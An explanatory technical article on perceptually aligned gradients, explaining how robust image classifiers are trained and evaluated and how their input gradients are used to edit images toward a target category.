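# Perceptually aligned gradients and classifier-guided image editing

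## What are perturbation limits, input gradients and robust classifiers?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each of its categories, such as "dog" or "cat". Almost all image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the scores through many steps of simple arithmetic, using adjustable numbers (the parameters) set by training on labelled pictures. We can use calculus to work out how each pixel would have to change to raise the "cat" score. Classifier-guided editing makes those changes a little at a time until the classifier labels the picture "cat".

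How an edited picture looks depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) ran the same edit, with the same limit on its size, on three networks. The edit produced a grainy version of the original picture on an ordinary network, but something that resembled the target category on two networks built to withstand small perturbations. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already reported this effect on photographs of animals in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They pushed each picture away from its own category without specifying a target, and with robust networks the result could often pass for a different animal. Ross and Doshi-Velez had noticed something similar on digits and written characters around the same time. Researchers call a gradient perceptually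 aligned when following it adds or removes features that people associate with the category.

### Pixels, logits and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A 224 × 224 picture has 150,528. Researchers usually scale the values to run from 0 to 1 and treat the list as a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per number. An edit is a second list of the same length, called the perturbation δ, and the edited picture is x + δ.

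Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. Natural images lie in a thin region of it, called the data manifold. How thin is hard to measure, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tried two methods on a standard collection of 32 × 32 pictures and found that images of a single category vary along only about 10 or 20 of the 3,072 dimensions.

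The network turns x into one raw number per category, the logits z₁ to z_K, where K is the number of categories. The softmax formula then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three categories and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. Multiplying every logit by ten keeps the ranking but pushes the first probability above 0.9999, so two classifiers that always give the same answers can differ wildly in apparent confidence. (This causes trouble when people try to measure robustness, as explained below.)

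The input gradient is the derivative of one of these outputs with respect to every pixel value, while the network's parameters stay fixed. It has one entry per pixel value, and an entry of 0.5 means that raising that value by 0.01 should raise the output by about 0.005. For a small perturbation, the output changes by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the matching perturbation entry. That sum has 150,528 terms for a 224 × 224 picture, so changes too faint to see at any one pixel can still add up to a large change in the output. The approximation holds only close to x, so editing methods take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again.

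One can differentiate the target's logit, its log-probability, or the loss, which training tries to minimize. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to the correct category y. This loss is near zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. The choice of quantity has some effect on the pictures. Kaur and colleagues got more convincing results by raising the target's logit than by lowering the loss.

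The gradient has the same shape as the image, so it can also be viewed as an image. Tsipras and colleagues did this with the gradient of the loss, which they only scaled and clipped. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the picture, while those of the standard networks looked like noise.

### How to measure the size of a change

Two measures dominate. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

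‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖_∞ = max |δ_i|

A perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is an upper limit on the size of a change to a picture, under a measure such as L2 or L-infinity. These two sizes can differ a lot for the same change. Raising all 3,072 values of a small picture by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 0.55. Raising a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both measures. A small L-infinity budget therefore allows a faint change everywhere but not one bright dot, while an L2 budget allows most of the change to be concentrated in one part of the picture.

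L2 sizes also grow with the number of pixels. The same change of 0.01 has an L2 size of about 3.9 on a 224 × 224 picture, seven times as much as on a 32 × 32 one. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, scaled their perturbation limits for training in roughly this way, using 0.5 for 32 × 32 pictures and 3 or 3.5 for 224 × 224 ones. An epsilon means little without its norm, the image size and the scale of the pixel values.

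### Adversarial examples, and edits that really change the picture

If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is an image x + δ, with δ inside the budget, that the same classifier labels incorrectly. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that perturbations invisible to people can cause these errors.

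When we call a classifier's answer to a perturbed image wrong, we assume that the perturbation has not changed the right answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) make this assumption explicit in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, where the ideal set of allowed perturbations contains every change that leaves a human observer's answer the same. Nobody knows how to write that set down, so researchers instead limit perturbations to a small L2 or L-infinity norm. An edit is label-preserving if people still name the original category afterwards, and "adversarial attack" normally refers to this kind of edit.

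A label-changing edit alters an image enough that people name a different category. Tsipras and colleagues trained their robust animal classifier with an L2 budget of 1 and then edited pictures with a budget of 40. They point out that changes of that size could change the image's true class, and that training a network to ignore them would be impossible. Researchers still call the results "large-epsilon adversarial examples", which is slightly misleading because if the edited picture now shows a cat, a classifier that labels it "cat" is correct.

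Whether an edit preserves the label depends on what viewers see in the picture, not on the size of the budget alone. Kaur and colleagues compared three networks with the same L2 budget of 40, and the edit made with the standard network still looked like a noisy copy of the original. Someone therefore has to look at the edited pictures, and in much of this work the researchers did so themselves. Ganz and colleagues state that they judge alignment this way, as Tsipras and colleagues had done.

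### How to train a robust classifier

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, puts an attack inside that average:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here L is the loss, y is the correct category of picture x, and E is the average over pictures. The inner "max" means searching for the perturbation, within the budget, that makes the loss on a training picture as large as possible. The outer "min" means adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures, with the original labels still counted as correct. Training alternates between these two steps, which takes a lot of computation because every parameter update needs a new round of attacks.

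If one could solve the inner problem exactly and the resulting loss were small for every picture, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on those pictures. In practice the search is approximate and usually uses projected gradient descent, which takes small steps along the gradient and moves the result back within the budget whenever it goes outside. To check how much such a search might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. The clustering is decent evidence that the search finds perturbations about as damaging as any gradient-based attack can find, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated worse points could exist.

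Tsipras and colleagues illustrate what adversarial training changes with a simple mathematical model, an artificial task with two categories. One feature of the input matches the right answer 95% of the time. A very large number of other features are each shifted slightly towards the right answer. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their average is right more than 99% of the time, so a classifier trained for high accuracy should use it. An attacker who can move every feature by twice that slight shift makes the weak features favour the wrong answer, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 1% or less. The single strong feature remains reliable because the attacker's change is tiny compared with its value. In this task, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Real photographs are much messier, and the proof shows only that such a conflict between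 ordinary accuracy and robustness can exist. Still, the model helps explain how a standard classifier can rely on thousands of faint regularities, and why adversarial training discourages it from doing so.

The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which adds separate random Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, runs an ordinary network on each copy and averages the outputs. From that average one can calculate an L2 distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same. This guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the average is estimated from a finite number of copies.

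### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test pictures that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might make the classifier get some of those pictures wrong.

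The bound can be very loose if the attack is weak. A classifier can inflate its logits without changing any answers. If the correct category's probability gets close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, the attack has no direction to follow, and the classifier looks robust when it isn't. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a published model for which almost every gradient entry was zero for this reason. Dividing the model's logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work.

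Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the classifier and uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients don't protect against it. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

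*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, which is still the leaderboard's standard tool according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). One standard network tested by Salvatore and colleagues had 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures described below, but 0% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models, which run up to 2024. At the same budget, the most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it still fails on about a quarter of the pictures under attack. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017, but they used their own attacks, so the comparison is loose. The robust models were also less accurate on unperturbed pictures than standard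 networks of the same or a similar design, by between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and budget.

### Diffusion models and the score

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures by removing noise. In training it receives pictures mixed with random noise and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at each step. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the score, ∇ₓ log p(x), which is the gradient of the log-probability of an image under the distribution of the training pictures at the current noise level. The score and the input gradient both have one entry per pixel value, but the score points towards more probable pictures, while the input gradient points towards pictures that the classifier rates higher for some category. *Which Models have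 Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measures perceptual alignment by comparing the input gradient with the score. Many papers also use "class score" for a classifier's logit or probability, which is a different quantity.

### The datasets

Four collections of labelled pictures come up again and again in this research.

| Dataset | Content | Usual image size | Values per image | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
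| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour pictures of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs of animals, objects and scenes | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 |
| Restricted ImageNet | the animal photographs from ImageNet, regrouped | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 9 |

Restricted ImageNet exists because adversarial training on all of ImageNet was difficult and required a lot of computation. Its nine classes are dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The dog class merges 118 ImageNet categories, most of them breeds. The robust classifier that Santurkar and colleagues trained on all thousand classes in 2019 was only 45% accurate. Robust models have improved since then. The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel counted average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy at an L-infinity perturbation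 limit of 4/255.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are too simple to show whether edits work on realistic photographs. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a brown smear with two dark spots can pass for a deer. Restricted ImageNet is harder to categorize because its photographs are full-sized but its classes are broad. An edit has to get fur and eyes roughly right, but the classifier only has to tell dogs from fish, not one breed of terrier from another.

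## How does a classifier's gradient edit an image?

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which adversarial training also uses to find perturbations that increase the classifier's loss. For editing, we use PGD to raise the classifier's score for a chosen category, and we usually allow much larger changes to the image.

### The procedure

Suppose we have a photograph x of a dog and want the classifier to label it "cat".

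1. Choose the target category t ("cat"), a budget ε and a step size α. Start with a perturbation δ that is zero everywhere, or with a small random one.
2. Run the classifier on x + δ and compute the loss for the target, −log p_t. The loss is large at first because the classifier gives "cat" a low probability.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move δ a short distance against the gradient, which lowers the loss.
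5. If δ is now larger than the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that fits (the projection).
6. Clip every value of x + δ to the valid range, normally 0 to 1.
7. Go back to step 2 and repeat, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

As a formula, with f for the classifier and L for its loss:

g = ∇ₓ L(f(x + δ), t)

δ ← clip( project( δ − α · s(g) ) )

The function s turns the gradient into a vector of length 1, measured with the same norm as the budget, so each step covers a distance α. Under the L2 norm, s divides the gradient by its length.

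Projection under L2 rescales the whole perturbation. With a budget of 40, a perturbation of size 50 shrinks to 80% at every pixel and keeps its pattern. Under L-infinity, projection reduces any entry with magnitude above ε to magnitude ε and leaves the others unchanged. Clipping is necessary because an image file can only store values within a fixed range, which is 0 to 255 for ordinary 8-bit images, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Clipping only moves values back towards the original, so it can't push the perturbation over budget, though it may leave part of the budget unused.

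For a classifier made by randomized smoothing, Kaur and colleagues estimated the gradient at each step by averaging it over 20 noisy copies of the picture.

The number of steps matters as much as the budget. The table lists L2 settings from two groups. Santurkar and colleagues edited pictures to demonstrate what a robust classifier can do, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) edited pictures to show to human observers. The last column is the number of steps times the step size, which is the farthest the edit could travel if every step has the stated length.

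| Edit | Budget ε | Steps | Step size | Greatest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Santurkar and colleagues, animal photographs to other classes | 300 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, horses to zebras and back | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, smallest budget | 0.1 | 200 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, largest budget | 50 | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |

In the horse and zebra edits, 80 steps of 0.5 cover a distance of at most 40, so the step count limited the edit and the budget of 60 had no effect. Gaziv and colleagues calculate that two 224 × 224 pictures can be at most about 388 apart and that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so an edit with a budget of 300 could replace the photograph with a different one. A quoted epsilon can therefore be a very loose limit on the edit. Gaziv and colleagues' settings allow enough steps to travel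 40 to 80 times the distance to the edge of the budget, which leaves plenty for improving the perturbation once it gets there. Editing 100 pictures took them under five minutes on a single graphics processor, which is little computation by current standards.

### What to aim for

The untargeted version replaces the target t with the original category y and climbs the loss instead of descending it:

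δ ← clip( project( δ + α · s(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ), y)) ) )

This edit makes the picture less of a dog, in the classifier's terms, without specifying what it should become. We can still work out where it tends to go. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss shows that the step direction, before s rescales it, is

Σ p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y), summed over every category i other than y

where z_i is the logit of category i and p_i its current probability. Each wrong category pulls on the picture in proportion to its probability. Take the earlier example with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and suppose that the first category is the original. The second category then has 2.7 times the weight of the third, and if the step raises the second category's probability, its weight grows further. An untargeted edit therefore tends to end in a category that the classifier already rated fairly high.

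For a targeted edit, the same calculus gives ∇z_t − Σ p_i ∇z_i, with the sum now over all categories. If "dog" starts with a probability near 1, this is roughly the gradient of the cat logit minus the gradient of the dog logit, so the edit raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit. Maximizing the target's logit directly uses only the first term. It also keeps changing the image after the target's probability is close to 1, when the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero. This may partly explain why Kaur and colleagues found logit edits more convincing, though they did not test the explanation.

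An edit can also aim at two categories at once. Gaziv and colleagues tried pairs such as frog and bird, or primate and crab, by giving each category a target probability of one half:

L = −½ log p_a − ½ log p_b

This loss is lowest when both probabilities equal one half. The gradient vanishes at that point, even if most of the budget remains and the picture still shows little of either animal. Gaziv and colleagues therefore added a term that raises both logits, which made the edit use more of its budget. They saw that the edits often combined features of the two animals in one figure instead of placing them side by side. Targeting three categories at once was much harder within an L2 budget of 30, and success depended more on the starting picture.

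A target need not be a category at all. Just before a network computes its logits, it holds a list of numbers, often called the representation or the features, and each logit is a weighted sum of them. One can replace the loss with a distance in this feature space and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Gaziv and colleagues used this to reach animals outside their nine classes. They averaged the features of 60 pictures of the new animal and moved the edited picture's features towards that average, so they didn't have to train a new classifier. Santurkar and colleagues raised a single feature within a region that the user marks, and subtracted a penalty for changes outside it:

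maximize R(x′)_f − λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

Here x′ is the edited picture, R(x′)_f is the value of feature f, m is a mask equal to 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With suitable features, this paints grass or sky onto part of a photograph.

A standard network edits images poorly even when the target is another picture's features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10 that started from a randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until its features approximated those of a different target picture. With a standard network, the result tended to look more like the starting picture than the target.

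### How the norm shapes the edit

An L2 budget allows a faint change everywhere or a strong one in a small area. On a 224 × 224 image, a budget of 30 can change every value by about 0.077 (20 levels on the 0-to-255 scale), or turn a patch of about 17 × 17 pixels from black to white.

The norm also determines the step s(g). The best step v is the one that makes v·g (each entry of v times the matching gradient entry, added up) as large as possible while keeping the size of v at 1. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives the answer for three norms. (The signs flip if the aim is to lower the loss.)

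- Under L-infinity, v = sign(g). Every value moves by the same amount, up or down.
- Under L2, v = g/‖g‖₂. Every value moves in proportion to its gradient entry.
- Under L1, which measures the sum of the absolute changes, only the value with the largest gradient entry moves.

The L-infinity step therefore discards most of the information in the gradient. A pixel value with a gradient entry of 0.001 moves as far as one with an entry of 10, whereas the L2 step moves the second 10,000 times as far. If a classifier's gradient is strong on an animal's head and faint in the background, the L2 step mostly changes the head, while the L-infinity step changes the background as much as the head. Repeating the step reduces this effect a little, because a value whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and ends up close to where it began.

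The L1 step changes only one pixel value at a time, which is slow. It also ignores the limits on pixel values. Each value must stay between 0 and 1, so it can change by at most 1, and an L1 edit of size 12 has to change at least 12 values. *Mind the box* (2021) works out the best L1 step within these limits, and the number of values that step changes depends on both the gradient and the picture. Projection under L1 also favours concentrated edits, because the standard algorithm, described in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), shrinks every entry of the perturbation by the same amount until the smallest become zero.

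Gaziv and colleagues compared L2 and L-infinity edits by eye and found similar effects, with the L2 pictures slightly cleaner. The norm used to train the classifier seemed to matter more: networks trained against L-infinity perturbations were significantly worse at guiding edits towards a chosen category. When Santurkar and colleagues used such a network to turn zebras into horses, the edits didn't work properly, apparently because the network had learned to associate "horse" with blue sky. An L2-trained network succeeded at the same task. They attribute the failure to the two-category task being too easy, since a classifier can do well on it by using the background. Neither comparison was a careful test of the norm, so the evidence for preferring L2 in image editing is fairly weak.

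### A worked example

A toy example with 101-pixel images shows why two gradients can produce such different edits with the same budget. Each classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so its gradient is the list of weights. One pixel is meaningful, because people would look at it to tell the categories apart, and the other 100 are irrelevant. The standard model and the aligned model both give the meaningful pixel a weight of 1. The standard model also gives each irrelevant pixel a weight of 0.5, while the aligned model gives those pixels no weight.

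With an L2 budget of 1, the best edit follows the weights. The standard model's weights have a length of

√(1² + 100 × 0.5²) = √26 ≈ 5.10

Dividing each weight by 5.10 gives the perturbation. The meaningful pixel moves by only 1/5.10 ≈ 0.196, and each irrelevant one by 0.098. The meaningful pixel raises the score by 0.196, and the irrelevant pixels raise it by 100 × 0.5 × 0.098 ≈ 4.90, which is 96% of the total increase of about 5.10. For the aligned model, the whole budget goes into the meaningful pixel, which moves by 1 and raises the score by 1.

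For the same budget, alignment multiplies the meaningful change by 5.1 and divides the change in score by the same factor. The factor is the same because both effects come from the length of the standard model's weights.

The difference is even greater if we edit only until the answer changes. Suppose the score has to rise by 2. The standard model needs an L2 change of 2/5.10 ≈ 0.39, and the meaningful pixel changes by just 0.077. The aligned model needs a change of 2.0, all of it in the meaningful pixel, which is 26 times as much as that pixel changes for the standard model. The aligned model is therefore harder to fool, and an edit that does change its answer also changes what people see in the image.

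The choice of norm affects this lesson. The next table gives the best edit for a budget of 1 under each norm.

| Norm | Standard model: score | Standard model: meaningful pixel | Standard model: each irrelevant pixel | Aligned model: score | Aligned model: meaningful pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 5.10 | 0.196 | 0.098 | 1 | 1 |
| L-infinity | 51 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

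Under L-infinity, the meaningful pixel changes by the same amount in both models' edits, but the standard model's edit also changes 100 irrelevant pixels by that amount, which hides the meaningful change. Under L1, the two edits are identical, but this depends on the weights in the example. If one irrelevant pixel had a weight of 1.01, the standard model's L1 edit would change only that pixel.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general argument for L-infinity perturbations. If a linear classifier has n weights with an average absolute value of m, changing each pixel by at most ε can raise the score by up to ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels. The paper also tested a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though the perturbation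 had no recognizable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Weights learned from real data can also resemble those of the aligned model. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels with almost no relation to the answer, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels whose relation to the answer exceeded a threshold set by the training budget. The next section explains why.

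### What the example leaves out

A linear score has the same gradient for every image, so the best edit towards "cat" would add the same pattern to a picture of a dog as to a picture of a lorry, and a single step would find it. A neural network's gradient depends on the image, and each step changes the image, so later steps can follow quite different directions from the first.

Researchers disagree about how close to linear neural networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and a single step along the sign of the gradient, with a budget of 0.25, caused one of their networks to misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges this explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of pixel space and change slope at the borders. The paper found that the original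 and perturbed images lay in different regions, and that the network was significantly less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. This is evidence against near-linearity as the cause, but the single step still works, so the gradient at the starting point must remain useful some distance beyond its own region.

The original picture's gradient becomes less useful as the budget grows. When Mądry and colleagues searched from random starting points, the perturbations they found resembled that gradient less as they got larger, and some pointed partly against it. The toy model has a single best L2 edit, whereas these searches ended at many different perturbations with similar losses, about as far apart as randomly chosen points within the budget. The loss was lower halfway between two of them, so averaging two good perturbations gives a worse one. These were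 untargeted attacks with small budgets, but there is little reason to expect a unique answer from a targeted edit with a budget of 40.

If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, no edit can change the aligned model's answer. Its pixel would have to move by 2.0 to overcome the margin, and clipping would stop it before then. In photographs, meaning is spread over many pixels, so an edit can combine many smaller changes.

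The toy example's least realistic simplification is probably that each pixel is either meaningful or irrelevant. In a photograph, the same pixels carry both robust features, such as the outline of an ear, and fragile ones, the faint regularities that a standard network uses. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that networks link the two kinds of features. A classifier trained on data where only fragile features were useful still did well above chance on test pictures where only robust features were useful. If the two were unrelated, it should have performed at chance. A standard network's noisy-looking gradient may therefore contain more of the target category than the toy example suggests, mixed with so much else that people can't see it.

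## When does a gradient align with human perception, and why?

Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments "only exploratory". They reasoned that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes that people also ignore, so the network should come to rely on features that people can see. They also blended original photographs with their edited versions in varying proportions, producing a plausible series of in-between animals. Until then, this had mostly required generative models.

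This left open whether the effect came from robustness itself or from some peculiarity of adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues, who named the effect "perceptually aligned gradients", compared two robust networks, one of which helps to answer this. They trained it on ImageNet pictures with random Gaussian noise, never on adversarial perturbations, and made it robust by smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Edits made with it still resembled the target classes, even for starting photographs and targets chosen at random.

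Kaur and colleagues also generated images without starting from a photograph. They started from a random image that matched a class only in the averages and correlations of its pixel values, then raised the class's logit. The results looked like the class but were often incoherent. The "solar dish" image, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. With a smoothing noise level of 1.0, the edits tended to produce a single object, while at 0.25 they scattered pieces of it around the picture. More smoothing makes a classifier more robust and less accurate, so the edits changed along with robustness. Kaur and colleagues cautiously suggested that aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers.

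### Three phenomena with one name

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that researchers use the term for three different observations.

One meaning of "perceptually aligned" is that the gradient, viewed as a picture, highlights the relevant regions. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, for example, it is strong on the dog's head and weak on the grass. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in their gradient pictures, and Ganz, Kawar and Elad use the term in this sense when they train networks for alignment directly.

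Another meaning of alignment is that following the gradient for many steps generates an image that looks like the target class. Kaur and colleagues used the term in this sense.

The remaining one concerns saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly it affects the output. A method called SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, and its maps look sharper than those from a single gradient. The derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives, so with u as the random noise,

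∇ₓ E[f(x + u)] = E[∇ₓ f(x + u)]

SmoothGrad therefore computes the input gradient of a smoothed classifier, even if nobody set out to build one.

These observations are related, but one can occur without the others. A saliency map usually shows only the size of each gradient entry, whereas an edit also depends on its sign, so a gradient with the right sizes but scrambled signs would give a fine map and a useless edit. A sharp map may also reveal little about the classifier. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, review earlier checks in which several methods with cleaner-looking maps gave much the same map after researchers randomized the model or its training labels. For image editing, the ability to generate images matters most, but most of the theory below concerns which regions and directions the gradient favours.

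### How researchers judge alignment

The usual test for alignment is to make a large targeted edit and look at the result. This is close to circular, because if "the gradient is aligned" means that following it produces a recognizable cat, then alignment can't explain why the edit produced one. The viewer also usually knows the target, which makes it easier to see a cat in an ambiguous image. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, noted that claims about robust networks and human perception were based mostly on visualizations, and called for formal verification.

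*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) measured alignment by how accurately a classifier could label pictures of the gradients, on the assumption that a well-aligned gradient should be recognizable. This replaces human judgment with another network, which may recognize patterns that people can't.

Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradient with the score from a diffusion model. The model estimates the score by denoising the picture, subtracting the original and dividing by the noise variance:

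score ≈ (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

where D is the denoiser and σ the noise level. They then measured how similar the classifier's gradient and the score look, using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes both images through AlexNet, an older image classifier, and compares the activity inside the network. It is a distance, so they plotted 1 − LPIPS, which is higher for more similar images.

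This is an improvement because the score comes from a separate model and nobody has to look at an edit, but it has weaknesses. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well on ordinary pictures, but gradients are a different kind of image. The measurement also still depends on human judgement, because before running the comparison, Srinivas and colleagues chose by eye the noise level that made the score look best. High similarity to the score is evidence of human alignment only if the score itself shows what people associate with the class.

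### What adversarial training does to a gradient

The linear classifiers that distinguished 5s from 7s show the basic mechanism. A classifier with weights w gives an image x the score w·x, and the label y is +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. The classifier is correct when the margin, y(w·x), is positive. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

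Now consider one pixel. Let μ_i be the average of y·x_i, which measures how closely the pixel's brightness goes with the answer. If its weight has the right sign, the pixel contributes this much to the average margin under attack:

|w_i| · (|μ_i| − ε)

The contribution is positive only if |μ_i| is greater than ε. Tsipras and colleagues trained this classifier with a budget of 0.2. A pixel with |μ_i| = 0.05 then changes the margin by −0.15 per unit of weight, so the classifier does better under attack by ignoring it. Ordinary training has no such cost, and even the 0.05 is worth having. (The calculation uses the average margin, while training minimizes the loss, so the actual threshold needn't be exactly ε.)

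A neural network isn't linear, but a similar result holds approximately for small budgets. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, approximate the loss near a training picture by a straight line and obtain

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖

Adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The penalty uses the L2 norm for an L2 perturbation budget and the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, for an L-infinity budget. Ordinary training orients the boundary between the categories, and the penalty makes the classifier's output vary more smoothly.

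Helland and VanHoudnos propose that the boundary's orientation and smoothness are enough to make edits recognizable. They reason that the orientation points the gradient towards regions where real pictures are common, and smoothness keeps the edit from getting stuck before it arrives. Their evidence is qualitative, mostly a comparison of edited pictures from networks with different smoothness penalties, in which the less robust networks gave less recognizable edits. They avoid the common word "interpretability" because they doubt that a recognizable gradient explains how the classifier decides.

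The L2 penalty treats every direction in pixel space alike, so this account leaves it unclear why the penalty should remove the noise from a gradient but keep the ears.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues try to fill the gap with the data manifold. At a picture on the manifold, the tangent space is the set of directions in which a small step stays on it. Write P for the projection onto that space. Any gradient then splits into an on-manifold part, P∇f, and an off-manifold part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths add up:

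‖∇f‖² = ‖on-manifold part‖² + ‖off-manifold part‖²

A penalty on the left-hand side shrinks both the on-manifold and off-manifold parts. But the classifier needs the on-manifold part to tell the training pictures apart, because they differ from one another only along the manifold. It can lose the off-manifold part without misclassifying any of them, so training should remove that part first.

Srinivas and colleagues present this as an argument, not a proof. For linear models there is a firmer result. A linear model that minimizes squared error with a penalty on its squared weights has weights of the form

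w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_N x_N

a combination of the training pictures themselves. A perturbation at right angles to all of the training pictures leaves the output exactly the same.

Two definitions make the idea measurable. Let u be random noise and u_off its off-manifold part. A classifier output f has relative off-manifold robustness ρ if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

A small ρ means that off-manifold noise causes little of the total change in the output. With ρ = 0.1 and small noise, the average squared response to off-manifold noise is at most a ninth of the response to on-manifold noise. The output has on-manifold gradient alignment ρ if

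‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖² ≤ ρ

which limits the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent, with the same ρ, as Gaussian noise shrinks towards zero.

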